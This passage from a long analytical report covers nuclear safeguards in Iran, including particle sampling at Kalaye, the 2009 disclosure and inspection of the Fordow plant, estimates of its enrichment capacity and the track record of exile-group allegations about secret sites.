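Cleaning a building thoroughly is difficult because the owner has to remove the particles from every floor joint, duct and pipe, whereas the inspector needs to find only a few. Iran had rebuilt part of Kalaye to defeat the sampling, but on 16 September the IAEA told Iranian officials that the August samples contained both HEU and LEU particles that did not match Iran's declared stocks. This case does not show how often cleaning fails, because a successful clean-up leaves no particles and so rarely becomes known.

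### The October letter

Four days earlier, the Board had given Iran until the end of October to remedy its failures and answer the IAEA's questions. Iran still resisted in early October, telling inspectors that it had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye. On 16 October Rouhani promised ElBaradei full disclosure within a week, and Aghazadeh followed with a letter dated 21 October.

In it Iran acknowledged "a limited number of tests, using small amounts of UF6" at Kalaye. The tests ran between 1999 and 2002, and in the last series Iran enriched uranium to 1.2 percent. Iran later said it had fed gas into as many as 19 machines in 2002. The gas was the missing 1.9 kilograms, which came from China, according to the Los Angeles Times. The supposedly scrapped centrifuges had been in storage in Tehran, and Iran showed them to inspectors at Natanz on 30 and 31 October. There were no detailed technical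 reports of the tests, but the man who had run the research from 1992 to 2001 produced his personal notebooks.

The missing gas held only about 1.3 kilograms of uranium, including about 9 grams of uranium-235, while a kilogram of weapon material contains about 900 grams of uranium-235. The tests were still legally important because the IAEA judged that the equipment at Kalaye had been suitable for pilot-scale isotope separation. That made the workshop a nuclear facility under the safeguards agreement, and Iran should have declared it.

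Iran also admitted in the letter to a laser enrichment programme between 1991 and 2000 that used 30 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal. It acknowledged that between 1988 and 1992 it had irradiated 7 kilograms of uranium oxide in a reactor and extracted a small quantity of plutonium, the other material used in nuclear weapons. The IAEA told its Board in November that Iran had been developing centrifuge enrichment for 18 years and had failed to report many activities, but that it had so far found no evidence linking those activities to a weapons programme.

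Iran said the letter gave a full picture, but the letter omitted drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, and Iran's work on it. The IAEA came to suspect the omission from talks with former Iranian officials and from its inspections elsewhere, and Iran acknowledged the drawings in January 2004. Iran said it had neglected to mention them because of time pressure, an explanation the IAEA called "difficult to comprehend".

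The particles were not sufficient evidence of the tests. By Iran's own account, the tests reached only 1.2 percent enrichment, so they could not have produced HEU. A workshop that had only assembled contaminated second-hand parts, without using any gas, might also have contained HEU particles. The missing gas and the experts' judgement were more direct evidence of testing. But the particles did show that enriched uranium had been present in a place where, according to Iran, nobody had handled uranium. Iran had to explain them before the Board's deadline, which probably hastened its admission.

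A less famous sample from the same summer contradicted Iran more clearly. Iran had repeatedly denied making uranium tetrafluoride, the compound used to make UF6. In July, tests on waste from a Tehran laboratory detected the compound, made from depleted uranium. In August, Iran acknowledged that it had made the compound in the 1990s from uranium it had previously declared lost during processing.

Samples can also be consistent with a false explanation. Inspectors found particles of UF6 when they swabbed the building where the cylinders of the gas had supposedly leaked. The IAEA still rejected the leak explanation as technically implausible. After Iran admitted using the gas at Kalaye, the agency asked how and when the particles had got into the building.

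### Contaminated parts from Pakistan

At meetings in August 2003, Iranian officials said that the HEU particles found at Natanz had arrived on centrifuge components bought abroad. Iran later gave the same explanation for Kalaye. This contradicted its earlier claim that the programme was home-grown. The officials also said that Iran had decided in 1985 to pursue centrifuges, had received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and had bought about 2,000 components, in a trade that ran through the Khan network.

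Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran* lists three possibilities that IAEA officials were considering that autumn: Iran had enriched the uranium itself, the parts had been contaminated, or Iran had bought HEU on the black market.

By February 2004, sampling had shown that the Iranian-made parts carried mostly LEU while the imported ones carried both LEU and HEU, and that the contamination at Kalaye differed from that at Natanz. If contaminated imports were the only source, the Iranian-made parts should have picked up roughly the same mixture of particles as the imported ones, and the two sites should have looked alike.

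The oddest result was uranium enriched to 36 percent, which came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye. Imported parts carried only negligible traces of it. The IAEA wrote that the amount in the room suggested "more than just trace quantities", and noted that certain research reactors outside Iran use such uranium. Inspectors later also found it at Farayand Technique, a Kalaye subsidiary near Esfahan. In June 2004 the IAEA thought it probably could not trace this material to parts from the main supplier country.

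The evidence that could settle the matter was in Pakistan, and neither Iran nor the IAEA controlled access to it. By February 2004 the IAEA had asked the supplier country to let it take samples where the centrifuges were thought to have come from. In January 2005 inspectors took swipe samples in another country where, according to Iran, middlemen had stored the parts before shipping them. Goldschmidt (2005) reported to the Board that the IAEA had received centrifuge components on 21 May 2005 from a member state, which SpaceDaily identified as Pakistan.

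The results mostly favoured Iran. In the Associated Press' *Tests Support Iran’s Claims on Uranium* (2005), an unnamed Western diplomat said that the traces of HEU had come from imported equipment. This counted against the US allegation that Iran had made the material. ElBaradei was more careful in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, saying that the analysis tended, "on balance", to support a foreign origin for "most of the observed HEU contamination".

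That conclusion left some of the HEU unexplained, and he did not extend it to the LEU. In November 2005, the agency was still analysing the sources of the LEU particles and some of the HEU particles (IAEA, 2005). The 36 percent material is likely to be some of the unexplained HEU, because it had matched the imported parts poorly.

Iran had therefore lied about testing centrifuges with uranium, but its denial that it had made the HEU was probably true for most of the particles. A government that has lied about one thing may still be telling the truth about another, and inspectors needed different evidence to judge each claim.

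### Samples need an address

Inspectors sampled Kalaye because someone had already named it. The same was true years later at Turquzabad, a warehouse district near Tehran. The IAEA had asked to see the Kalaye workshop months before it had the particle results from Natanz. Those results strengthened the case for going to Kalaye by suggesting that Iran had handled undeclared uranium, but they did not show where. Satellite images would not have helped much either, because Kalaye was a small workshop with a plausible trade and had no vast excavation like the one at Natanz.

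Even with a name, inspectors had to wait for Iran's permission, and Iran used the delay to move machines and rebuild rooms.

A named site can also turn out to be the wrong one. On 8 July 2003 the NCRI announced another secret enrichment facility, in an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, west of Tehran. According to Reuters' *PRESS CONFERENCE IN WASHINGTON BY THE NATIONAL COUNCIL OF RESISTANCE OF IRAN* (2003), the group declined to identify its sources or offer substantive evidence. Iran let inspectors visit three locations there on 5 October, and they saw no work they could link to enrichment. They took samples anyway, because a site that never held centrifuges can look much like one its owner has emptied.

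## Fordow: watched for years and disclosed in September 2009

By 2009 Natanz was a bad place to make material for a bomb. Inspectors visited often and their cameras covered the cascades, so they would notice an attempt to enrich uranium to weapons grade. If Iran expelled them, other governments would assume it was trying to do so. An Iranian leader who wanted to keep the option of making a bomb would do better with a secret second plant. Senior US officials gave reporters this reasoning in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), and said that US intelligence and its allies had therefore spent several years looking for one.

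The Fordow plant lies inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of Qom. According to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), US officials said it was in a tunnel complex on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's elite military force.

### From Iran's letter to the inspection

Iran announced the plant first, by three days. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), a November report to the Board, Iran wrote to the agency on Monday 21 September 2009 that it had "decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant", which would enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent. It said the infrastructure was in place and construction was under way. It promised more information "in an appropriate and due time" and did not say where the plant was.

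On Wednesday President Barack Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the site when they met in New York. On Thursday afternoon American, British and French intelligence officers briefed the IAEA in Vienna. On Friday morning Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced the discovery at a summit in Pittsburgh. In the White House's *Statements By President Obama French President Sarkozy And British Prime Minister Brown* (2009), Obama called the plant's "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful programme.

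Inspectors had waited nearly six months to take samples at Kalaye, but they got access to Fordow faster. ElBaradei obtained Iran's agreement in Tehran on 4 October, and inspectors toured the plant on 26 and 27 October. Iran let them see every area, photograph the equipment and take environmental samples. They found a plant laid out for 16 cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in total. Workers had installed mounting pads, pipes, cables and the traps that freeze uranium gas out of the lines, but had not connected them, and the building contained no centrifuges yet. Iran said it had brought in no nuclear material and planned to start the plant in 2011.

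Iran also said that some of the equipment had come from Natanz, and that it would assemble centrifuges for Fordow there. By mid-November, inspectors had made 31 unannounced inspections of the main plant at Natanz since March 2007, and their samples matched the enrichment levels Iran had declared, but neither the inspections nor the samples had revealed Fordow.

The IAEA told Iran that the late disclosure made it less confident that there were no more hidden plants. Iran replied with a new declaration that it had no other undeclared nuclear facility "currently under construction or in operation". This wording did not cover plants that Iran had decided to build but had not started. On 6 November the IAEA wrote again to ask whether there were any.

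### Why a tunnel proved little

The earliest public pictures of the site are commercial satellite images. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009), an analysis for ISIS, compares several of them. Images from June 2004, March 2005 and January 2006 show two covered tunnel entrances and a heap of excavated earth, with little change over that period. An image from June 2006 shows no construction either. By mid-June 2007, there were building materials, and possibly cement stores, near the entrances.

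None of this points to centrifuges. Unlike the open halls at Natanz, Fordow had no visible floor area from which to estimate how many machines would fit. Analysts can roughly estimate the amount of rock removed from the heap of earth, but they can't tell from it what was installed inside.

Iran also had many tunnels. It told the IAEA that it had set up "contingency centers for various organizations and activities" because of threats of attack, and Brannan notes tunnel facilities on military bases across the country. If there were 50 tunnels and one held a centrifuge plant, someone who flagged every tunnel as a centrifuge plant would be wrong 49 times out of 50.

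Analysts singled out this site partly because of its air defences. Western officials quoted in the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* said that the Revolutionary Guard had set up an anti-aircraft missile battery at the foot of the mountain. Analysts wondered what the missiles were protecting, and satellite images then began to show heavy digging. The battery made a nuclear site more likely, since a government with limited air defences presumably puts them near what it values most. But a command bunker might merit a battery too, and at that stage the mountain was still one of several suspect sites. Some analysts thought it could be a decoy to draw attention away from the real facilities, according to a French security consultant cited in Truthout's *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack*.

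When a reporter asked the White House officials why they had not spoken up years earlier, one conceded that such a site "could have multiple uses" at a very early stage of construction.

### What the pictures could not show

The same official said that "from the very beginning" the United States had information that Iran intended the site as a secret centrifuge plant. Both statements can be true if the information about intent did not come from the images. He said the governments then waited until construction "caught up with that intent".

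According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran reveals it has a second uranium plant*, analysts used US satellites to watch for deliveries of narrow piping and vacuum equipment, which they knew from studying Natanz. Their confidence rose substantially in 2009, when Iran began installing equipment to prepare for centrifuges. The US government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, a set of prepared answers for officials, dates the change to "earlier this year" and attributes the "high confidence" to accumulated evidence.

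Nobody has said publicly where the other evidence came from. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, spoke only of "inputs from multiple intelligence disciplines". But there is good reason to think it was detailed. On 25 September the officials told reporters that the plant would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, and a month later inspectors found that it had room for about that many. An analyst can't get that number from images of the mountainside. The IAEA also told its Board that several member states had supplied extensive information on the plant's design, and that this information was consistent with what the inspectors saw. Somebody had probably obtained drawings, purchase records or intercepted messages, or had talked to a person who knew the layout.

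The inspection confirmed that the plant was for centrifuges. It could not confirm that Iran meant to make weapon material there, because an empty hall for 16 cascades looks much the same whether its owner plans to enrich to 5 percent or 90 percent. The prepared answers were more reserved on this question than the briefing. They contained a statement that most plants of this size could make HEU and a refusal to discuss the intelligence further. In September 2009 the public case for a weapons purpose depended on the plant's secrecy and size. Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 added evidence about the plant's purpose.

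In remarks to CNN that US Central Command republished, US defence secretary Robert Gates said there was no reason to put a peaceful plant so deep underground or to hide it for so long. Iran replied that other countries were threatening to bomb Natanz. That explains the depth quite well, and some of the secrecy, because a reserve plant is safer if the attacker doesn't know where it is.

### What 3,000 centrifuges can do

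Anyone can check the argument from size. Iran said it would install the IR-1, the first-generation centrifuge it was already running at Natanz. The Critical Threats Project (2016) assumed 0.9 SWU per centrifuge per year, roughly what those at Natanz achieved in late 2011. At 0.8 to 1 SWU each, 3,000 centrifuges perform 2,400 to 3,000 SWU a year.

*Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares separative work to pumping water. The same pump can lift a lot of water a short way or a little water a long way. A power reactor needs a lot of uranium enriched a little. At the rate assumed earlier for Iran's planned reactors, a 1,000-megawatt reactor, about the size of the one at Bushehr, needs about 100,000 SWU a year. Fordow would have needed 33 to 42 years to enrich one year's fuel for it.

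A weapon needs a small amount of highly enriched uranium. Making each kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent tails, takes the 193 SWU calculated earlier and about 218 kilograms of feed. A common working figure for one weapon is 25 kilograms, which takes about 4,800 SWU.

The plant needs to do much less work if it starts from 3.5 percent LEU and leaves tails as rich as natural uranium. Each kilogram of product then requires $\frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W} \approx 32$ kilograms of feed and leaves about 31 kilograms of tails, and the separative work formula gives

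$$\frac{\text{SWU}}{P} = V(x_P) + \frac{W}{P}\,V(x_W) - \frac{F}{P}\,V(x_F) = 1.758 + 31.01 \times 4.869 - 32.01 \times 3.085 \approx 54$$

so 25 kilograms takes about 1,350 SWU.

The time needed depends heavily on how well the machines work. These figures assume that all 3,000 run without interruption or losses:

| SWU per machine per year | SWU per year, whole plant | 25 kg from natural uranium | 25 kg from 3.5% LEU |
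|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1,320 | 44 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 2,400 | 24 months | 7 months |
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 19 months | 5 months |
| 2.0 | 6,000 | 10 months | 3 months |

White House officials said the plant was the right size for "a bomb or two a year", while the prepared answers issued the same day gave a figure of about one. Neither estimate included its assumptions. If each centrifuge produces 0.8 to 1 separative work units (SWU) a year, two bombs a year is about right if Iran starts from low-enriched uranium, but three or four times too high if it starts from natural uranium.

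The prepared answers contain a hint about the assumed rate. According to the U.S. government, Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges, enough to fuel Bushehr. That would require each machine to perform nearly 2 SWU a year, and at that rate Fordow could make a little over 25 kilograms a year from natural uranium. If the officials assumed the same rate for both sites, they were describing what the machines might do one day. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that 3,000 IR-1s would need two years per bomb at the rate they were then achieving, and that Iran would have to quadruple that rate to match the American projection.

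Two groups of analysts argued about this rate for weeks. Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of FAS had written that Fordow was poorly suited to making reactor fuel or bombs. In *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, Barzashka derived a figure of 0.44 SWU per machine from the IAEA's data on Natanz. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment*, replied that even 0.6 to 0.7 was "undoubtedly too low", because many of the centrifuges the IAEA counted as enriching were idle or broken. They expected new cascades at Fordow to reach 1.0 to 1.5 SWU, which would yield 20 to 30 kilograms of weapon material a year. They also assumed 0.5 percent tails, which cuts the work per kilogram by a fifth but uses almost twice as much uranium.

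The disagreement was partly about whose measurements to use. Iran estimated that Natanz produced 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride between November 2008 and October 2009, while the IAEA's independently calibrated readings came to 814 kilograms. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, used the IAEA's figure and accused ISIS of relying on Iran's. They had the better account of how the machines were performing in 2009. Their prediction that improvements would be gradual was less accurate, since Natanz had reached 0.9 SWU by late 2011, about double their number.

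The amount of uranium needed also depends on the weapon's design. Albright and Brannan allowed for designs that need only 15 kilograms. Barzashka objected that using less uranium requires a more sophisticated bomb, which takes longer to design and would almost certainly need a test, so the extra design time would cancel out the time saved on enrichment.

The supply of uranium was at least as big an obstacle as the centrifuges. The 25 kilograms would take about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium, three times what Iran had secretly imported in 1991. Barzashka and Oelrich pointed out that Iran would also need a second secret plant to turn it into gas, because inspectors were watching the one at Esfahan. Starting with LEU would be much quicker, and by the end of October 2009 Iran had made more than enough of it at Natanz for one weapon. But the IAEA had that material under seal and on camera. Once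 inspectors noticed that it was gone, Iran would have to finish enriching it before it was stopped, and Barzashka and Oelrich thought Iran would do better to expel the inspectors and use the much larger plant at Natanz. Albright and Brannan answered that bombers could probably destroy Natanz, while a plant inside a mountain might survive long enough to finish the enrichment.

Fordow's size rules out reactor fuel as its purpose, since even at 2 SWU per machine it would cover only about 6 percent of one reactor's needs. Its size is weaker evidence that it was meant for weapons, because a small plant has other possible uses. Iran called it a pilot plant, which is not very convincing. Iran already had one at Natanz, and Crail (2009), in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, observed that Fordow did not seem set up for the small test cascades that such a plant uses. Iran's other explanation,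 that Fordow was a reserve to keep enrichment going if Natanz were destroyed, is harder to dismiss. Such a reserve would not fuel a reactor, but it would preserve the skills and the machines. It would also preserve the option of a bomb, so Fordow could have served both purposes. Barzashka and Oelrich thought that Fordow made most sense as one of several plants, and they saw some support for this in Iran's announcement soon afterwards that it planned ten more enrichment sites.

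"Configuration", the other word in Obama's phrase, got less explanation. Fordow's cascades were to have about 190 centrifuges each, compared with 164 at Natanz. A diplomatic source told Crail that Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the space, and that this proved the tunnels had not been dug for enrichment.

### When Iran had to declare it

From February 2003, Modified Code 3.1 required Iran to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. On 29 March 2007, Iran told the IAEA that it was returning to the old 180-day rule, under which its disclosure of Fordow was early. Crail, in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, quotes President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as saying that Iran had reported the plant 18 months ahead, "and this should be appreciated, not condemned".

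The IAEA had rejected the change of rule before Fordow became public. In March 2009 its legal adviser said that such arrangements "can only be amended or suspended with the agreement of both parties". On this reading, Iran was bound by the modified rule throughout, whether it decided to build Fordow in 2006, 2007 or 2008. The IAEA's November report used Iran's own date, the second half of 2007, and found that Iran's silence until September 2009 was still "inconsistent with its obligations".

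Even if Iran was entitled to withdraw, it broke a rule that it accepted at the time if it decided on the plant before 29 March 2007. The White House officials said that construction had begun before then, while Iran was "legally bound to declare it".

The public evidence favors their view but does not prove it. Iran told the IAEA that its military had prepared the site as a general-purpose shelter, and that the Atomic Energy Organization received it and began building the plant in the second half of 2007. The IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onwards. Brannan found no activity on 10 June 2006 but extensive activity by mid-June 2007, and Iran's withdrawal fell about midway between those dates. If the IAEA and Brannan are both right, work resumed in the second half of 2006, before Iran withdrew. Member states also told the IAEA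 that design work had begun in 2006.

However, satellite images can show when the digging took place but not when Iran decided to build an enrichment plant there. Cement by a tunnel entrance in June 2007 is consistent with an enrichment plant under construction, but also with soldiers finishing a shelter that they would hand over a month later. Brannan thought the enrichment plant very likely and concluded that Iran's date was wrong. He may be right, but the images alone can't rule out the handover. The IAEA asked for the original design drawings and for access to the project manager and the designers, since a dated drawing of a cascade hall would be far better evidence than any satellite image.

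The UN Security Council had also demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment-related work. Iran's work at Fordow violated that demand, whichever of the proposed dates is correct and whichever version of Code 3.1 applied.

On 27 November the IAEA's Board called on Iran to stop building the plant. According to Crail, 25 members, including Russia and China, voted in favour, three voted against and six abstained.

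### Porter's objections

Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist who wrote for Inter Press Service, was the most persistent critic of the American account, and some of his objections hold up well.

The best one concerns Iran's motive for writing the letter. The White House officials told reporters that the United States had "learned that the Iranians learned" that the secret was out, and that Iran confessed for that reason. In Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up*, Porter noticed that "we learned" became "we believe" later in the same briefing, which suggests that the officials were inferring the motive. The government's prepared answers support him, since they give "We do not know" as the reply to why Iran had decided to reveal the plant.

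The intelligence agencies drafted that answer themselves. It wasn't a polite refusal, because elsewhere in the document they wrote things like "We cannot provide specifics" when they did not want to answer. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since it is possible to know that a government has discovered a leak without knowing whether the leak caused its next move. But the reporters came away much more certain about Iran's motive than the agencies were.

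Porter argues that Iran never meant to hide Fordow from the IAEA indefinitely and was waiting for a useful moment to disclose it. A little evidence supports this. On 22 September, the day after the Fordow letter, Iran also sent the IAEA design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin, which the agency had been requesting since December 2007. Talks with six world powers were due on 1 October, so Iran may have been trying to improve its record before then. But it would have had as much reason to do this if it had just found out that Fordow had been discovered. The Los Angeles Times reported that Ahmadinejad seemed surprised and angry when an interviewer told him what Obama was about to announce, though he may have been surprised only by the publicity.

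Porter also argued that the Obama administration had no plan to tell the IAEA anything until Iran's letter forced it to. This is probably wrong. By the U.S. government's account, its leaders had ordered a finished briefing by the third week of September and meant to disclose the site early in any talks with Iran. Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* also reported that the administration had intended to confront Iran later that year. These accounts come from officials with reputations to protect, but three intelligence services could hardly have agreed on a detailed technical presentation in the three days after Iran's letter. Porter's claim that no one had set a date for using the presentation is better supported.

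He quoted a former US official who doubted that the agencies had hard evidence of an enrichment plant: "I think they didn't have the goods on them." The October inspection is strong evidence against this view, because it showed that the agencies had correctly stated the plant's function and number of centrifuges before any inspector went in.

His second article, in Common Dreams (2009), made a stronger point, based on a joint estimate that the US intelligence agencies had published in November 2007. They judged that Iran's covert enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and "probably had not been restarted through at least mid-2007". Porter inferred that Iran did not start on Fordow until well after its withdrawal from Modified Code 3.1. But the estimate is evidence of what analysts believed in 2007, and they could have missed the start of a project inside a mountain. The estimate is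 harder to reconcile with the officials' claim that they had known the site's purpose "from the very beginning". If the agencies had good information in 2006 or early 2007 that Iran was building a secret centrifuge plant, they should not have judged that covert enrichment work was probably still halted. The information may have arrived after they had finished the estimate, or it may have been too weak to change it. The government said only that the discovery did not "in and of itself" contradict the estimate.

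Two of Porter's supporting points fail. He wrote that an official had admitted in the briefing that the United States first saw construction consistent with enrichment in early 2009. In the transcript, the official declined to give a date and said that the case had become very strong "within the last few months", which describes confidence in the case. Porter also relied on a remark by Ali Akbar Salehi, the new head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, that the organization had taken over the site only in 2008. Five days after the article appeared, Iran wrote to the IAEA that the handover took place in the second half of 2007.

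Porter and Crail give different reasons for Iran's withdrawal from the modified rule. Porter points to American threats, including a large naval exercise in the Gulf that began two days before the letter, and quotes an Iranian politician who said that information on nuclear sites could help the Americans. Crail describes the withdrawal as a response to a second round of UN sanctions. Iran may have had both reasons, and it may also have wanted to avoid reporting a plant it already had.

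### The decision to wait

The CIA had known about the site for three years when it was announced, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). Panetta learned of it in January 2009, before taking over the agency, and Obama learned of it from his advisers before his inauguration. The IAEA did not get its detailed briefing until 24 September 2009, whereas the United States had apparently handed over coordinates for Natanz within about a year of first suspecting the site.

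Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, after the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons, they waited to disclose Fordow until they were completely confident. Newser's *CIA Knew of 'Secret' Iran Facility* reports that European allies urged immediate disclosure in 2009 once the agencies were confident.

A reporter at the Pittsburgh briefing argued that waiting makes a plant harder to get rid of, because by then it exists. Iran used the years to finish the tunnels and install most of the fixed equipment. The delay also gave Iran the chance to write to the IAEA first and claim that it had volunteered the information.

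Early disclosure had serious drawbacks too. In 2007 the United States could have pointed only to a tunnel on a military base. Iran could have refused a visit by saying the tunnel was unrelated to nuclear work, or shown inspectors an empty shelter and then installed its centrifuges in a different one. It would also have learned which of its mountains the United States was watching. In October 2009 inspectors photographed piping for 16 cascades, which ruled out the explanation that the site was a shelter.

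Waiting worked because Fordow's purpose became clear one to two years before the plant could operate. Iran was installing centrifuge infrastructure in early 2009, US agencies thought it could not start enriching before 2010, and Iran planned to start in 2011. The governments could not have known in 2006 that they would have this much time. At Natanz, inspectors had apparently been surprised to find a cascade already running.

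### The analysts who kept watching

More detail about the surveillance came out in June 2025, after American aircraft bombed Fordow. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the work of two officers at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which specialises in deeply buried targets. In DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), he recounts that one of the officers was taken into a vault in 2009 and shown photographs and classified intelligence on "a major construction project in the mountains of Iran". A colleague soon joined him, and the two studied the site for more than 15 years.

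Caine said the officers studied the geology, the rock Iran discarded, the building materials and their origins, the ventilation and exhaust shafts, the electrical and climate systems, and every piece of equipment that went in or out. An enrichment plant needs electricity, cooling and fresh air however deep it is, so it must have connections to the surface. In 2009 the inspectors had noted a utilities building with transformers and water chillers. The list also reflects the officers' assignment, which was to work out how to destroy the plant. They concluded that no existing American weapon could do it, which led to the development of the bomb that the aircraft eventually dropped.

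Caine said that the officers "knew from the very first days what this was for", because nobody builds an underground complex with centrifuges in a mountain for a peaceful purpose. He was praising his staff four days after the bombing, and he compressed 15 years into one account. Fordow had no centrifuges when inspectors visited in October 2009. The officers also started work in the year when the agencies reached high confidence, so they probably already had the agencies' conclusion. His account says much about how to study a buried plant whose purpose is already known, but very little about how analysts picked out this tunnel in 2006.

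## How often the exile group's later claims proved right

The NCRI kept announcing secret sites after Natanz, often at press conferences in Washington. Some of the claims came from the MEK and others from Alireza Jafarzadeh, who stopped being the NCRI's Washington spokesman in 2003 but kept naming sites. The table lists the main claims since 2002. "Unresolved" means that no known finding by inspectors or independent analysts settles the matter.

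| Date | Site | Claim | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Lashkar Ab'ad | Laser enrichment | Iran admitted a pilot plant that autumn | Confirmed |
| May 2003 | Lavizan-Shian, Tehran | Undeclared nuclear site | Iran razed it before inspectors came; the IAEA linked it to an undeclared programme in 2025 | Partly right |
| July 2003 | Kolahdouz, Tehran | Enrichment | Inspectors saw no such work at three locations | Probably wrong |
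| November 2004 | Second site in Lavizan, Tehran | Centrifuge enrichment | The IAEA asked to visit | Unresolved |
| 2005 | Parchin | Laser enrichment in a tunnel | Iran had already refused a follow-up visit to the base | Unresolved |
| September 2010 | Behjatabad-Abyek | Centrifuge plant under construction | The tunnels exist, but their purpose is unknown | Unresolved |
| July 2013 | Near Damavand | Nuclear site in tunnels | No known inspection | Unresolved |
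| February 2015 | "Lavizan-3", Tehran | Enrichment with advanced centrifuges | Analysts found an identity-card factory | Wrong |
| October 2020 | Sorkheh-Hessar | Preparation for nuclear tests | No known inspection | Unresolved |
| January 2025 | Shahrud | Warheads for missiles | No known inspection | Unresolved |
| May 2025 | "Rainbow Site", Semnan province | Tritium for warheads | No known inspection | Unresolved |

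The group's best results date from 2003. The Jewish Press credits it with naming Lashkar Ab'ad and Lavizan-Shian that May, and Iran International's *Exiled opposition group says Iran hid nuclear weapons hub in desert* also credits it with exposing Lavizan-Shian, a research centre in north-east Tehran. *New Allegations Against Iran* (Prasad and Cirincione, 2004) recounts that Iran had taken down the buildings and scraped the ground by the time inspectors arrived in June 2004. Iran attributed the demolition to a dispute between the city and the Defence Ministry. The inspectors' samples contained no nuclear material, but the IAEA noted that the razing would have made any such material very hard to detect. The agency did not conclude that the site had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme until the Director General's report of 31 May 2025.

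In November 2004 the NCRI said that the work at Lavizan-Shian had moved to a 60-acre defence site in the same part of Tehran, and that Iran was secretly enriching uranium there. It also said that A. Q. Khan had given Iran some HEU in 2001, and that Iran aimed to have a bomb by mid-2005, two years earlier than Israel estimated, but Iran did not have one by then. In 2005 Jafarzadeh told Reuters that Iran was enriching uranium with lasers in a tunnel at Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran, according to The Electricity Forum's *Iranian Exile Says Uranium Enriched at Secret Site*.

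The group's more recent claims mostly concern weapons work, which can be harder to check than enrichment because much of it needs neither uranium nor a large hall. Israel Hayom's *Exiled opposition group claims secret nuclear site revealed* (2020) reports the group's claim that geophysicists at Sorkheh-Hessar, east of Tehran, were preparing for underground nuclear tests. The Algemeiner's *Iran Covertly Developing Nuclear Warheads to Be Placed on Missiles* (2025) reports its claim that a satellite programme at the Shahrud missile site was cover for work on warheads. Straight Arrow News' *Satellite images allegedly show secret Iranian nuclear weapons site* describes its claim that the "Rainbow Site", a 2,500-acre compound, passes as a chemical plant and extracts tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a warhead's yield. Iran denies all of these claims.

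### The laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad

Laser enrichment separates uranium-235 from uranium-238 using light tuned to affect only uranium-235. It needs no rows of centrifuges, and a laboratory doing it can look much like any other laser laboratory.

In July 2003 the IAEA asked to visit Lashkar Ab'ad and Ramandeh, two places near Hashtgerd, because "recent reports in open sources" had alleged nuclear work there. Iran refused at first, then let inspectors in during their visit of 9 to 12 August. Officials told them that the Lashkar Ab'ad laboratory had originally worked on fusion research and spectroscopy and now developed copper vapour lasers. A week later Iran wrote that it had a substantial laser programme but was not currently using lasers to separate isotopes.

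Ferguson and Boureston (2004) treat the August visit as confirmation, but the IAEA's account places confirmation later. In early October, under questioning, Iran acknowledged importing a laser laboratory in 1992 and a large vacuum vessel in 2000. Inspectors took samples at Lashkar Ab'ad on 6 October and saw the vessel in a warehouse at an agricultural and medical centre in Karaj. Officials there said it had never been used and was packed for return to the manufacturer. In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted to a laser enrichment programme and said that the programme's last year was 2000. Within about ten days, Iran had also admitted that it set up a pilot enrichment plant at Lashkar Ab'ad in 2000 and ran experiments with undeclared uranium metal there from October 2002 to January 2003.

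The exiles were therefore right about both the place and its purpose. But Iran says it dismantled the equipment and moved it to Karaj in May 2003. If the group named the site that same month, the publicity may have prompted the move, although nobody has established which came first. Inspectors still got their answer because they kept asking about the imports and the Board had set Iran a deadline.

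### Checking Lavizan-3 from outside

On 24 February 2015 the NCRI said that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 in a plant deep under Tehran's north-eastern suburbs. According to The Washington Times (2015), the plant supposedly used IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges, which are more advanced than the IR-1s at Natanz. Middle East Eye reported that the group told reporters it had "highly placed sources within the Iranian regime". The site belonged to Matiran, a company that makes passports and identity cards. The group presented a satellite image, a plan of four narrow underground halls and a photograph of a heavy door, which it said Iran had lined with lead to stop radiation leaks.

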